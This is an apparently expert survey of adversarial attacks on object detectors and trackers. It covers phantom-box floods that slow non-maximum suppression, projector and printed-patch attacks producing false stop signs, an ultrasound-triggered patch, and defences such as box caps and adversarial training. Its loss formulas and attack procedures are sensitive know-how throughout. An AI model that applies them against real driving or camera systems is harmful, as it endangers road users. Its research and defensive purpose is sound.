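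On a laptop with a Quadro T1000 GPU, YOLOv5s produced about 80 candidates on clean driving images, and NMS took 2.2 milliseconds. The strongest perturbation raised this to 19,200 candidates and 37.1 milliseconds, but the detector then found only 18% of the original objects. A milder perturbation preserved 77% of the objects, with 9,000 candidates and an NMS time of 13 milliseconds, and lengthened total processing time by 45%. Random noise of the same strength did not slow NMS.

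In a test on driving videos, the strongest perturbation raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second. The paper reports a 251% increase in processing time, but the new time is about 2.5 times the original, an increase of roughly 150%.

The trade-off between slowing the detector and preserving detections of real objects depends on the scene. In driving images, most objects are near the centre, and the optimiser placed the phantoms along the sides. The mixed photographs of PASCAL VOC have no such free area, and there a perturbation that preserved 72% of objects produced only 3,000 candidates and an NMS time of 5.4 milliseconds. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), which trains detectors to resist such attacks, treats lost accuracy as a normal side effect of the attacks.

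Shapira and colleagues argue that preserving the real detections helps the attack go unnoticed. However, many phantom cars remain in the final output alongside the real objects, and counting the boxes would reveal them. The researchers leave removing these phantom cars to future work.

The perturbation's effect also depends on the model. The one made for YOLOv5s produced 10 candidates or fewer on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 and did not slow them down, and independent tests have since found the same lack of transfer between YOLO versions. When Shapira and colleagues optimised one perturbation on all three detectors, it produced between 11,800 and 14,500 candidates on each. An attacker therefore does not need to know which of several models is in use, as long as that model was among those used for the optimisation.

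Schoof, Koffas and colleagues later changed the area term to lower the overlap between boxes more directly. Gu and colleagues cite an increase of up to 550% for this version on YOLOv5s, counting only the time spent on NMS.

### Overload: more candidates instead of smaller boxes

Chen and colleagues question whether shrinking the boxes is worth the effort. They timed the GPU version of NMS on artificial boxes and summarised the results as

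time ≈ s · ( |C|² + |B| · |C| )

where |C| is the number of candidates that enter NMS, |B| the number that survive and s a constant for the hardware. If every box survives, |B| equals |C| and the time is 2s|C|². If almost none survive, it is about s|C|². Preventing overlap can therefore at most double the time, while doubling the number of candidates quadruples it.

Their attack, Overload, drops the area and IoU terms and maximises only

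Σ F( confidence of candidate i )

Below the threshold, a candidate's confidence is its objectness multiplied by the class probability, and above the threshold it is the objectness alone. The function F, applied to this confidence, determines which candidates the optimiser gives the most weight. The derivative of log(x) is 1/x, which is 100 at a confidence of 0.01 and only 2 at 0.5, so weak candidates that have yet to pass the threshold get the most weight. The derivative of x²/2 is x, so stronger candidates get more weight. The image with the median processing time had 22,273 candidates with the logarithm and 6,934 with x²/2.

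A second component, which the paper calls spatial attention, divides the image into a grid and makes smaller changes to cells that are already full of boxes or where no more will appear. It raised the same figure to 24,000 for YOLOv5s, and from 16,755 to 22,363 for the smaller YOLOv5n. On a V100 GPU, the optimisation took about three minutes for sixteen images, while Daedalus took 145 minutes for ten.

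The main test used 1,000 COCO images and a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. With a limit of 25,200 candidates, the median time rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds for YOLOv5s and from 11.5 to 128.9 for YOLOv5n. More powerful GPUs slowed down less. The table gives the average time per image for YOLOv5s on a continuous series of images.

| Hardware | Clean images | Attacked images | Factor |
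|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms | 10.0 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms | 5.6 |
| A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms | 3.7 |
| A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms | 3.4 |

An attacker can slow a detector without altering every image. When a quarter of the images in the series were adversarial, the Jetson took an average of 81 milliseconds per image, processing 12.3 images per second instead of 43.5.

Chen and colleagues checked the formula on attacked images by varying the NMS overlap limit. On YOLOv5s, about 550 boxes survived at a limit of 0, where any overlap leads to deletion, and all 24,381 survived at a limit of 1. The median times were 200.0 and 245.4 milliseconds, respectively, close enough to support the claim that the number of surviving boxes has little effect on the time.

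The evidence is weaker for YOLOv5n. The median time was 128.9 milliseconds at a limit of 0.45, where 2,315 boxes survived, but 60.5 milliseconds at 0.8, where 10,020 survived. Neither the number of candidates nor the number of survivors explains this. The paper also gives two median times, 167.4 and 209.6 milliseconds, for what appears to be the same set of images without spatial attention, since the box counts are identical. The large slowdown on the Jetson is clear, but differences of a few tens of milliseconds between settings may be due to the measurement.

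On YOLOv8s, Overload produced 8,313 of a possible 8,400 candidates. Chen and colleagues did not time this test, and the 8,400 limit allows only a ninth as many pairs of boxes as the limit on YOLOv5. The attack was weak against SSD, producing roughly 300 to 1,000 candidates, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the softmax function that makes each box's class probabilities add up to 1. All these attacks were white-box, and noise made for one size of YOLOv5 did not work on another.

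### Groundswell: phantoms where there are few objects

Like Phantom Sponges, Groundswell uses a universal perturbation that preserves real detections. Phantom Sponges does this with a loss term that compares the boxes before and after the attack at every optimisation step. Groundswell instead learns where objects usually appear and uses a mask to steer the false boxes elsewhere. Gu and colleagues report that this shortened the optimisation by 80%.

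The table compares Groundswell with Phantom Sponges, both on YOLOv5s. The last column gives the increase over a clean image, in NMS time for Phantom Sponges and in total time for Groundswell.

| Attack | Candidates | Original objects still detected | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges, mild | 9,000 | 77% | 10.8 ms |
| Phantom Sponges, strong | 19,200 | 18% | 34.9 ms |
| Groundswell, mild | 13,000 | 64% | 8.8 ms |
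| Groundswell, strong | about 19,000 | 18% | 26.2 ms |

The added times can't be compared fairly, because Groundswell ran on desktop GPUs (an RTX 3090 in the mild setting) and Phantom Sponges on a laptop. The number of candidates and the share of detected objects can be compared more directly, although the test images may differ. In the strong setting, the two attacks have almost identical results. In the mild setting, Groundswell may have a small advantage, since an intermediate version of Phantom Sponges preserved 56% of objects with 13,800 candidates. The mask seems to save the attacker computing time more than it improves the result.

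Even a heavy flood of false boxes may not make a detector miss its deadline. A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Under the mild version of Groundswell, processing takes 24.0 milliseconds in total, which is within that limit. Only the strong version exceeds it, and the detector then loses most real detections.

### Steal Now and Attack Later: floods without the model's weights

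A black-box attacker trying to flood a detector sees only the boxes that survive the threshold and NMS, and so can't tell whether a weak candidate has come closer to passing. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024), from the group behind Overload, avoids this problem by starting with pictures of real objects instead of noise.

The attacker first runs an ordinary detector on a public dataset and stores the image regions it recognises as objects. The attacker then pastes these regions into the cells of a grid over the target image and checks the target model's output to see which cells now contain detections. Next, the attacker gradually makes the pasted objects fainter and replaces those the model no longer reports. The colours of the finished image stay within a fixed distance of those in the original. The choice of detector used to collect the objects made little difference.

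Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target detector reported more than 20 additional objects. They tested 100 images and allowed up to 4,000 queries in the attack phase. The table gives success rates with objects from COCO for two limits on how much a colour value may change.

| Target | Limit of 16 | Limit of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 15% | 81% |
| FCOS | 12% | 49% |
| RetinaNet | 9% | 37% |
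| Faster R-CNN | 10% | 35% |
| DETR | 7% | 29% |
| Google's vision service | 0% | 15% |
| SSD and Microsoft's Azure service | 0% | 0% |

A change of 32 brightness levels out of 255 is easy to see on a plain surface. Azure discards objects smaller than 5% of the image, so the attack can't make it report many small ones. The attack is also harder when the image size is unknown, because shrinking the picture erases the faint details the attack relies on.

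The paper is presented as a study of latency attacks, but it doesn't measure processing time. It assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of objects. The Jetson results contradict this for small numbers, since a clean image with 234 candidates took 16.7 milliseconds and one with three took 16.6. Twenty extra objects in the output may come from many more candidates, but the success rate doesn't show how many. Extra objects should not slow DETR, because it has no NMS. The experiment is therefore evidence that an attacker can make a commercial service report phantom objects without having its weights, but only indirect evidence that the service would slow down.

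Chen and colleagues put the average cost of an attack below one dollar. They quote a price of $1.50 per 1,000 requests for Google's service, so an attack that used all 4,000 queries would cost $6.

### Whole images and confined patches

None of the timing results above comes from a confined patch in the camera's view. Phantom Sponges and Overload change pixels across the whole image. Groundswell's mask steers phantoms into certain regions, but its pattern is still an overlay on the camera image. Steal Now and Attack Later can alter any cell of its grid. The main version of Daedalus changes all pixels, and a second version that limits how many pixels it changes still changed most of them.

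The exception is a set of printed posters that Wang and colleagues made with the Daedalus loss. They averaged the loss over frames of a filmed scene and over random positions, rotations and sizes, with the poster's side between 10% and 70% of the frame's shorter side. They also added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Indoors, the largest poster produced many false boxes at distances of 0.2 to 1.8 metres and up to 19.5 degrees to either side. The smallest worked up to 1.2 metres. Wang and colleagues did not time the detector.

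Quadratic growth is a disadvantage for an attacker who controls only a printed surface. A YOLO detector's candidates are spread evenly over the image, so a patch covering a fraction a of the image contains about a · N candidates, which form about a² · N² / 2 pairs. With N = 25,200, a patch covering 10% of the image contains 2,520 candidates and 3.2 million pairs, or 1% of the maximum. As a rough guide to the effect, the image least affected by Overload had 4,098 candidates, about a sixth of the limit, and took 18.7 milliseconds on the Jetson, only about two more than a typical clean image.

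This estimate assumes that a patch creates candidates only in the area it covers. It could also raise the scores of some neighbouring candidates whose receptive fields overlap it, but none of these experiments measured how many. A large slowdown of NMS probably requires control over most of the camera's view. Shapira and colleagues suggest a translucent sticker on the lens as a next step, and the developers of Groundswell propose a lens sticker or a projection onto a surface ahead of the car. According to Gu and colleagues, however, the documentation for Groundswell's code describes the attack as purely digital and its patterns as not optimised for physical use. A smaller flood may still affect the tracker that follows objects from frame to frame, because false tracks can accumulate there.

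## Timing tests on real hardware and on detectors without non-maximum suppression

The researchers who designed latency attacks measured most of the reported delays themselves, including the tenfold slowdown that Chen and colleagues found on a Jetson NX. Whether a large number of boxes would delay a working camera system also depends on the device, the format in which the detector runs, the deadline, and the software that uses the boxes.

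### EVADE's re-test of four attacks

*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) presents EVADE, a framework for assessing whether attacks on non-maximum suppression (NMS) are practical. The researchers applied it to the four NMS attacks with public code: Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Schoof and colleagues' revision of Phantom Sponges, and Overload. The tests covered 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, 3 datasets, 3 defences and 3 export formats, which are file formats for running a trained network in other software. They also covered INT8 quantisation, which stores a network's numbers as 8-bit integers to make it smaller and faster. The table follows Gu and colleagues' summary in their survey of latency attacks.

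| What changed between attack and test | Did the attack still work? |
|---|---|
| YOLO version or model size | No |
| Dataset, for the universal perturbations of Phantom Sponges and its revision | No, not even between two driving datasets |
| Export format | Yes |
| INT8 quantisation | Yes for Overload |
| Any one of the three defences | No, judged by the number of boxes after NMS |

Monteuuis and colleagues also report that the attacks did not produce the claimed delays, and that the actual delays stayed within the limits of the tasks that use the detector's output. They conclude that NMS latency attacks in their current form are "just fantasy".

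The transfer results are the best supported, and they agree with Shapira and colleagues' findings for Phantom Sponges. An attacker needs to know the exact version and size of the detector and, for a universal perturbation, the kind of scene. The conclusion about delays is less certain. Gu and colleagues point out that EVADE's hardware conclusion rests on analysis rather than on timing each attack on each platform. EVADE also assessed the defences indirectly, by counting the boxes that came out of NMS, although NMS time depends mainly on how many go in.

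At least one other group has reproduced a large slowdown. *Can't Slow me Down* reports that Overload raised YOLOv5s's time per image from 30.8 to 418.5 milliseconds on a Jetson Xavier NX using TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast inference. With YOLOv8s on the same device, the time rose only from 42.2 to 45.7 milliseconds. An attack can therefore be severe against one model and negligible against its successor, so both EVADE's scepticism and Chen and colleagues' tenfold figure would be reasonable for the systems they describe.

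The same experiment suggests why export formats offer little protection. The researchers converted only the network to TensorRT, so NMS remained the bottleneck. They found that TensorRT's own NMS plugin also slows down as the number of candidates grows.

### SlowTrack and attacks with a projector

In a car, the detector's boxes usually go to a tracker, which matches them with objects from earlier frames. If there are T existing tracks and D new boxes, the tracker fills a table of T × D possible pairs. It then searches for the best assignment, which in the worst case takes time proportional to the cube of the larger of T and D. False boxes increase D immediately, and those that become tracks also increase T in later frames because they stay in memory for a while.

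Ma, Wang and colleagues exploited this in SlowTrack (2024), which extends the Phantom Sponges approach to a pipeline of NMS and a tracker. According to *Can't Slow me Down*, SlowTrack raised the crash rate of a camera-based driving system to 95%. But the attack needs access to the digital image. In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues (2025) object that it alters the whole picture, including regions such as the sky that nobody can paint or project on, and that it computes a new perturbation for every frame after the first.

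Their own attack, DetStorm, uses a video projector. Monteuuis and Petit, two of EVADE's three authors, also worked on it. The attacker first optimises a separate pattern for each of 119 types of surface, such as roads, cars and buildings. During the attack, a camera films the surroundings, a segmentation network divides the picture by surface type, and a program joins the stored patterns into one image for the projector. An ordinary laptop updated this image about 29 times per second.

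Muller and colleagues carried out 34 such attacks, 15 of them in daytime, on an automated test car in residential and commercial areas while a human driver kept control. They recorded the car's camera view at 30 frames per second and later replayed it through YOLOv5s, NMS and the tracker SORT on five devices, including the GPU from the car. The table gives the total processing time in seconds.

| Device | Ordinary driving images | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
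|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 | 7.17 | 8.1 |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 6.05 |
| RTX 2080 Ti (in the car) | 0.062 | 1.79 | 3.0 |
| RTX 3070 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.60 |
| RTX 3080 | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.56 |

All five averages exceed 0.1 seconds, the limit that Muller and colleagues consider safe for driving. The ordinary images come from a public dataset rather than the same streets, so the ratios between the columns are approximate.

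The delays are hard to reconcile with other measurements. In simulated tests, DetStorm increased the number of reported objects by 506% on average. Yet when Overload produced about 24,000 candidates, YOLOv5s needed only 62 milliseconds per image on a GTX 1080 Ti, an older card than the one in the car. Muller and colleagues attribute 42% of the total time to the tracker, 41% to NMS and 17% to the detector itself, averaged over their experiments. At that average share, NMS alone would have taken about 0.7 seconds on the RTX 2080 Ti, more than ten times the total time per image on the older card. Differences in software, image size or timing method probably explain much of this gap.

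The choice of tracker also had a large effect. On the RTX 3080, the same false objects increased processing time about nine times as much with StrongSORT++ as with SORT, and about a quarter less with OC-SORT than with SORT. Much of the extra time with StrongSORT++ went into computing appearance features for each box.

A projector also has to cover most of the scene. With 82% of the view available for projection, the attack created only 20% as many objects as with the full view, and at 97% it created half as many. This supports the estimate that a small patch cannot slow NMS by much. The light must also be strong. On average, the brightest part of the pattern was 81% brighter than its surroundings.

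An attack that fails to slow a detector may still make its output wrong. Patterns made for YOLOv5s did not flood any other detector tested, including other sizes of YOLOv5. But in 63% of cases the other detector lost real objects, and in 16% it reported up to five false ones.

Muller and colleagues tested the effects of a delay in a driving simulator, using the open-source driving software Autoware and a scene in which a stalled car blocks an intersection. Whenever the delay reached 0.27 seconds, the camera system failed to respond to the stalled car. In clear weather the laser scanner (lidar) triggered a late emergency stop, but in rain it missed the stalled car and the vehicle crashed every time. The average delays on the two fastest cards are below 0.27 seconds, but their longest delays exceed it. The threshold applies only to this scene and depends on the vehicle's speed and distance.

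### TrackFlood: detectors without NMS

Removing NMS removes the bottleneck inside the detector. *Can't Slow me Down* timed DETR and its faster relative RT-DETR on images with up to 100 copies of an object, and the time hardly changed on either a desktop GPU or a Jetson. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 also work without NMS because they are trained to report each object once. But all these detectors can still report false objects, which a tracker then has to process.

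In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how false boxes affect processing time. They optimised universal perturbations separately for YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR on driving videos from KITTI. The loss favours more boxes above a confidence of 0.25 and greater distance between them, so that each false box is more likely to start its own track. A budget of 8/255 means that no colour value changes by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels.

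All timings come from a Jetson AGX Orin, which ran the detector on its GPU and the tracker on its CPU. The attack changed the detector's running time by no more than 1%. But with a perturbation of 8/255 on YOLOv10, it doubled ByteTrack's tracking time and raised OC-SORT's from 3.8 to 11.1 milliseconds.

The whole pipeline slows down less than the tracker, because the detector's part stays fixed. If the tracker accounts for a share s of the normal time and becomes m times slower, total time grows by a factor of

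1 + s · (m − 1)

For YOLOv10 with ByteTrack, tracking time grew by a factor m of 2.04 and total time by a factor of 1.47, which implies that the tracker's original share of total time, s, was about 45%. RT-DETR is a larger network, so the tracker takes a smaller share of total time and the same flood of false objects increases the total less. The table gives the factor by which total time grew and, in brackets, the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline.

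| Detector and tracker | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47 (0%) | 2.59 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) |
| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11 (0%) | 4.37 (17%) | 13.54 (100%) |
| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.18 (0%) | 3.08 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) |
| YOLO26, OC-SORT | 1.37 (0%) | 5.17 (69%) | 5.09 (72%) |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09 (0%) | 1.41 (0%) | 1.90 (26%) |
| RT-DETR, OC-SORT | 1.11 (0%) | 1.51 (14%) | 2.19 (78%) |

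Gu and colleagues treat 8/255 as the realistic setting and 32/255 as a stress test, and they associate severe deadline failures only with the latter. But in their measurements, OC-SORT already missed most deadlines with YOLO26 at 16/255. YOLO26 slowed no further above that setting because the number of boxes it reported had nearly reached its maximum, rising only from 88 per frame at 16/255 to 98 at 32/255. With YOLOv10, the number rose from 65 to 238 over the same range.

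Counting missed deadlines alone can overstate an attack's effect. A fourth tracker, BOT-SORT, takes a large, fixed amount of time to correct for camera movement. With RT-DETR, it missed 70% of deadlines at 4/255, but the attack had lengthened total time by only 1%, so nearly all of those misses must have had another cause.

The results also vary from one perturbation and set of frames to the next. Gu and colleagues measured RT-DETR with ByteTrack at 8/255 four times and got factors of 1.05, 1.08, 1.09 and 1.22. The detector reported 65 boxes per frame in the 1.22 run and 37 in the 1.09 run.

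Two features of the set-up could make a real system behave differently. Many of the phantoms were chairs, umbrellas and other objects that a driving system could discard before tracking. Gu and colleagues also ran the detector and tracker one after the other. If a system runs them in parallel on successive frames, the frame rate falls only once the tracker becomes slower than the detector. After that, the drop in frame rate can approach the tracker's own slowdown. The attacker in these tests had the model's weights and could edit the digital image, so the results do not show that a printed patch could overload a tracker.

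### Defences against slowdown

The simplest defence is to cap the number of boxes that enter the slow step. For NMS, Muller and colleagues found that delays stayed about the same with caps between 5,000 and 20,000 boxes and fell rapidly only at about 3,000. A traffic light detector could work with a cap of 1,000, since it needs to detect few objects. But a cap keeps the boxes with the highest scores, so if the phantom boxes outscore the real ones, the detector stays fast but misses the traffic light.

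Gu and colleagues placed a cap between detector and tracker and measured how many of the boxes reported on clean images it let through.

| Detector | Cap per frame | Clean boxes kept | Total time under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | none | 100% | 1.08 times normal |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| YOLO26 | none | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
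| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |

An 8% delay is too small to justify discarding 58% of RT-DETR's boxes. A cap would be more useful at 32/255, where frames miss their deadlines, but Gu and colleagues did not test it there. A cap also limits only new boxes, so a tracker that keeps lost objects in memory for 30 frames could still accumulate around 300 tracks under a cap of 10. TrackShield, a defence from the same group, therefore sets limits inside the tracker and removes tracks that are probably false.

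Raising the confidence threshold removes low-confidence phantoms, but it also removes low-confidence detections of real objects. In Muller and colleagues' tests against DetStorm, a threshold of 0.4 removed 33% of the real detections and 0.5 removed 71%. At 0.6, all real and false objects disappeared. An attacker who expects a high threshold can also optimise the phantoms to exceed it. Ma and colleagues reported that a higher threshold lowered recall and did not stop SlowTrack.

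The third approach changes the detector itself. *Can't Slow me Down* presents Underload, a form of adversarial training that takes the hardware into account. The researchers model NMS time for |C| candidates as

a · |C|² + b · |C|

where a depends on how fast the device compares boxes and b on how fast data moves between GPU and CPU. If the deadline is T and the network itself takes T₀, the detector stays on time as long as

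|C| < ( √( b² + 4a · (T − T₀) ) − b ) / 2a

(The paper prints this limit with a minus sign under the root and without the last b, which is probably a misprint, because a longer deadline would then allow fewer boxes.) Training then uses images perturbed to raise objectness, mainly in the background, because phantoms appear there with smaller pixel changes than on real objects. It continues until the average number of candidates on attacked images falls below the limit.

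On a Jetson Orin NX, Underload raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second and restored much of the lost accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, Overload reduced the mAP of an ordinary YOLOv5s to 4.5%, while the retrained version kept 53.3%. Retraining lowered accuracy on clean images from 73.3% to 68.9%.

Retraining reduced clean accuracy much more on driving images. On the BDD dataset, clean mAP fell from 50.7% to 34.6%, so a car would lose about a third of its normal accuracy on every drive, even if it were never attacked. Under the Overload attack, the retrained model scored 26.5%, compared with 4.7% for the ordinary model. For a driving system, a cap that normal traffic rarely reaches may be a better first step because it would reduce clean accuracy less.

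### Transferring a timing result to another device

The tests of Overload in *Can't Slow me Down* include four devices, all running the detectors in TensorRT. Times are in milliseconds per image.

| Device | YOLOv5s, clean | YOLOv5s, attacked | YOLOv8s, clean | YOLOv8s, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 42.2 | 45.7 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 18.2 | 21.7 |
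| GTX 1650 Ti laptop | 14.1 | 64.9 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 | 28.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

YOLOv5s became about 4.5 times slower on three of the devices and 13.6 times slower on the Xavier. The slowdown therefore depends on the device, which tests on only the first three could have missed.

The differences are larger still when measured against a deadline. At 30 frames per second, the Xavier has only 2.5 milliseconds to spare with YOLOv5s, and the full flood adds 387.7. If the added time grows with the square of the number of candidates, the share of the flood that is enough to miss the deadline is

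√( 2.5 / 387.7 ) ≈ 8%

The same calculation gives 45% for the Orin and 61% for the laptop. The RTX 4070 Ti Super still meets the deadline under the full flood. With YOLOv8s, the Xavier misses the deadline even without an attack.

The number of candidate boxes depends on the image and the model's weights, so a researcher can count them on one machine and expect a similar number on another that runs the same model, apart from small rounding effects. The researcher has to measure the time again for each device and software setup. Speed on clean images doesn't reliably predict speed under attack. In the DetStorm tests, the RTX 3080 was 2.6 times as fast as the RTX 3070 without an attack and no faster under one.

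One reason is that the bottleneck differs between devices. On the Jetsons, comparing boxes takes most of the extra time, so more GPU cores help. On desktop cards, transferring data between the GPU and CPU takes most of it, so extra cores make less difference. Even two tests on the same model of card may give different times if one runs on a shared server, where other users' programs compete for memory bandwidth.

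## Printed patches detected as objects that are not there

A printed sticker can be enough to make a detector report an object that isn't there, because only one candidate box has to clear the confidence threshold. Eykholt and colleagues showed this in 2018 with stickers that YOLOv2 reported as stop signs. To produce a flood of false boxes, an attacker needs control over most of the camera's view.

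### Raising a box out of the background

Their two-step loss, which takes a background box past the detection threshold of 0.1, can be written as a rule for a single box. The optimiser maximises

P_box, as long as P_box ≤ 0.2, and P_stop after that

where P_box is the objectness and P_stop the probability of the class "stop sign". (This version follows the paper's text. The printed formula instead rises with the class probability while the objectness is still below 0.2 and stays constant above that.)

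The program samples a new position for the sticker as it optimises, because each grid cell of YOLOv2 makes its own predictions and a pattern that fools one cell may fail in the next. For their printed attacks, Eykholt and colleagues also used a term that penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce, and one that measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(δ) = Σ ( | δ(i+1, j) − δ(i, j) | + | δ(i, j+1) − δ(i, j) | )

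Here δ(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j. In early tests without this term, the patterns were pixelated and lost their effect as the camera moved away.

Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The rate for a single sticker may be lower. The published frame shows four copies, and if each succeeded independently in 32% of frames, at least one would succeed in

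1 − 0.68⁴ ≈ 79%

They call the results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding real stop signs, and had optimised it over fewer transformations. The false signs were also more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement.

### Keeping a false sign in view from far and near

As a car approaches a poster, the poster grows from a few pixels to a large part of the camera image, and a pattern that works at one size may fail at another. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) addressed this with a nested poster for YOLOv3. They attacked only the finest of the detector's three grids, which has 52 by 52 cells and is meant for small objects. This grid relies on fewer pixels per object, and they consider it the easiest to fool.

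At a distance, the whole poster appears as a small object to this grid. Close up, only the centre of the poster is small enough to play that role. Whenever the program pastes in the poster at a small size, it therefore updates all the pixels, and at a large size it updates only those in the centre. The loss applies to the cell N in which the poster's centre lies:

L = ( 1 − C_N ) + β · Σⱼ ( p_Nj − yⱼ )²

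C_N is the objectness in that cell, p_Nj is the probability of class j, and yⱼ is the desired value, which is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for the other classes. The program has to find N again for every image because the poster's position changes.

Zhao and colleagues printed the pattern as a poster of 60 by 60 centimetres and filmed it with phones. They give an overall range of 1 to 25 metres and up to 60 degrees to either side, and they measured success as the share of video frames with a false stop sign. On a cloudy day, the rate was over 98% at all angles between 5 and 10 metres, and over 70% at up to 45 degrees between 10 and 15 metres. From straight ahead it stayed above 80% all the way to 25 metres. On a sunny day the poster also did well between 5 and 15 metres at up to 45 degrees, but beyond that distance the rate fell quickly, which they attribute to reflections. (The 92.4% in the paper's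 abstract comes from hiding a real stop sign indoors.)

They then filmed the poster from a moving car, starting 25 metres away. On a straight road, the false sign appeared in 63% of frames at 6 km/h and 76% at 30 km/h. At a crossroads where the car turned left, the rates were 81% and 78%. A passenger recorded these videos and the researchers ran the detector on them afterwards, so the tests did not use the car's own camera or software.

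The same poster also fooled detectors it was not made for, some more often than others. The table gives the share of frames in which a detector reported a false stop sign at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| R-FCN | 20% | 47.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 2% | 56.2% |
| SSD | 0% | 8.4% |

Each column comes from about 900 frames, or half a minute of film. Mask R-CNN's rate jumped from 2% to 56% between recordings, so the rate in one recording this short is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

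### A patch that needs a trigger

An ordinary printed patch affects every car that passes it, so a test vehicle with a suitable defence could find it before the intended victim arrives. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a patch designed to stay harmless until the attacker plays an ultrasonic tone at the victim's camera. The tone disturbs the motion sensor that the camera uses for image stabilisation. The camera then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs the picture in a predictable direction.

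The loss for a false object combines two demands:

L_trigger = − log( p_obj · p_t ) + ζ · L_box

L_no trigger = − log( 1 − max( p_obj · p_t ) )

Here p_obj is the objectness, p_t is the probability of the target class, and L_box is the error in the position of the false box. The program minimises the first loss on images with the chosen blur and the second on images with no blur or other kinds of blur.

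In simulation, Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the detector reported the false object with the blur and no false objects without it. Attacks succeeded 91.0% of the time against Faster R-CNN, 95.7% against YOLOv3 and 89.0% against YOLOv5. When patches were transferred between the two YOLO versions, the success rates were 87% and 94%, compared with 31% to 62% between either version and Faster R-CNN.

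In the outdoor tests, a phone mounted on a small self-driving vehicle filmed a 60 by 60 cm board, meant to be detected as a stop sign, as the vehicle drove towards it at 5 km/h. When the attack had access to the detector's weights, the detector reported a stop sign in an average of 100% of the best 50 consecutive frames and 86.4% of the best 150. On other detectors, the averages were 85.3% and 64.2%. These figures overstate the effect over the whole approach because they cover only the best frames. A video had about 300 frames, so 86.4% of the best 150 could mean a rate as low as 43% overall.

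False triggers averaged about 1% across driving speeds of up to 15 km/h and 2% across road surfaces. The sound limited the attack's range. With a 40-watt loudspeaker array at the roadside, the attack's success rate over the best 50 frames fell from 98% at 5 metres to 74% at 6 metres and 48% at 7 metres. The attack also requires a camera with this type of stabilisation, and both cameras tested were phones.

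### Photographs by volunteers in public places

In all these tests the attackers filmed their own patches. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) gave printed patches to 20 volunteers to photograph and let them choose the place, distance and angle. The resulting 1,011 photographs were the first public dataset of printed adversarial patches in real scenes.

It contains 60 patches. For each of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet), the researchers made a round and a square patch for each of ten COCO classes: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. They adapted their method from ShapeShifter, an attack on real stop signs. They optimised each patch for 500 iterations, pasting it into random COCO images at any rotation and at scales from 5% to 50% of the image. They printed the patches on matte card, 10 inches (25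 centimetres) across.

Each volunteer received three patches and photographed them with a phone in at least five public places during the summer of 2019. Every photograph shows exactly one patch, which typically fills about 2% of the picture. Annotators judged that 39.1% of the photographs showed the patch nearly head-on, 59.5% at an angle of up to 45 degrees and 1.5% at a steeper angle. The card was bent in about a quarter of the photographs.

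The photographs also contain real objects, so Braunegg and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which detections the patch had caused. A detection counts as a "fooling event" if it meets three conditions:

- Its confidence is above 0.30.
- Its IoU with the box that annotators drew around the patch is at least 0.10.
- Its box is no more than twice as large as the patch's box.

The low IoU limit keeps small false boxes that lie inside the patch, since a box covering a tenth of the patch has an IoU of 0.10. Raising the limit to 0.50 lowered the rates only slightly. The size condition excludes, for example, a real bench that the patch is lying on. A fooling event is "targeted" if the detector reports the class the patch was made for. The success rate is the share of patch appearances with at least one such event.

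For comparison, the researchers pasted each patch into 15 COCO images, where it filled 5% to 25% of the picture. The table gives each patch's success rates on the detector it was made for.

| Detector | Intended class, digital | Intended class, photographed | Any class, digital | Any class, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
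| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The wrong labels often matched the shape of the card. In the digital test, the detectors frequently reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. In the photographs, they labelled round patches as kites, umbrellas, frisbees or sports balls, and square ones as televisions, handbags, books or kites. None of the photographs shows an ordinary card of the same shape and colours for comparison, so some of the unintended labels may be mistakes that any colourful square or disc would cause. The rates for the intended class are better evidence of an attack, although some patches contain recognisable pieces of the target, such as apple-like patterns.

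In the photographs, patches mostly transferred poorly between detectors. Patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended class on RetinaNet in 37% of digital tests but only 5% of photographs. The patches made for SSD were an exception, as they worked better on Faster R-CNN (14% of photographs) than on SSD itself (6%).

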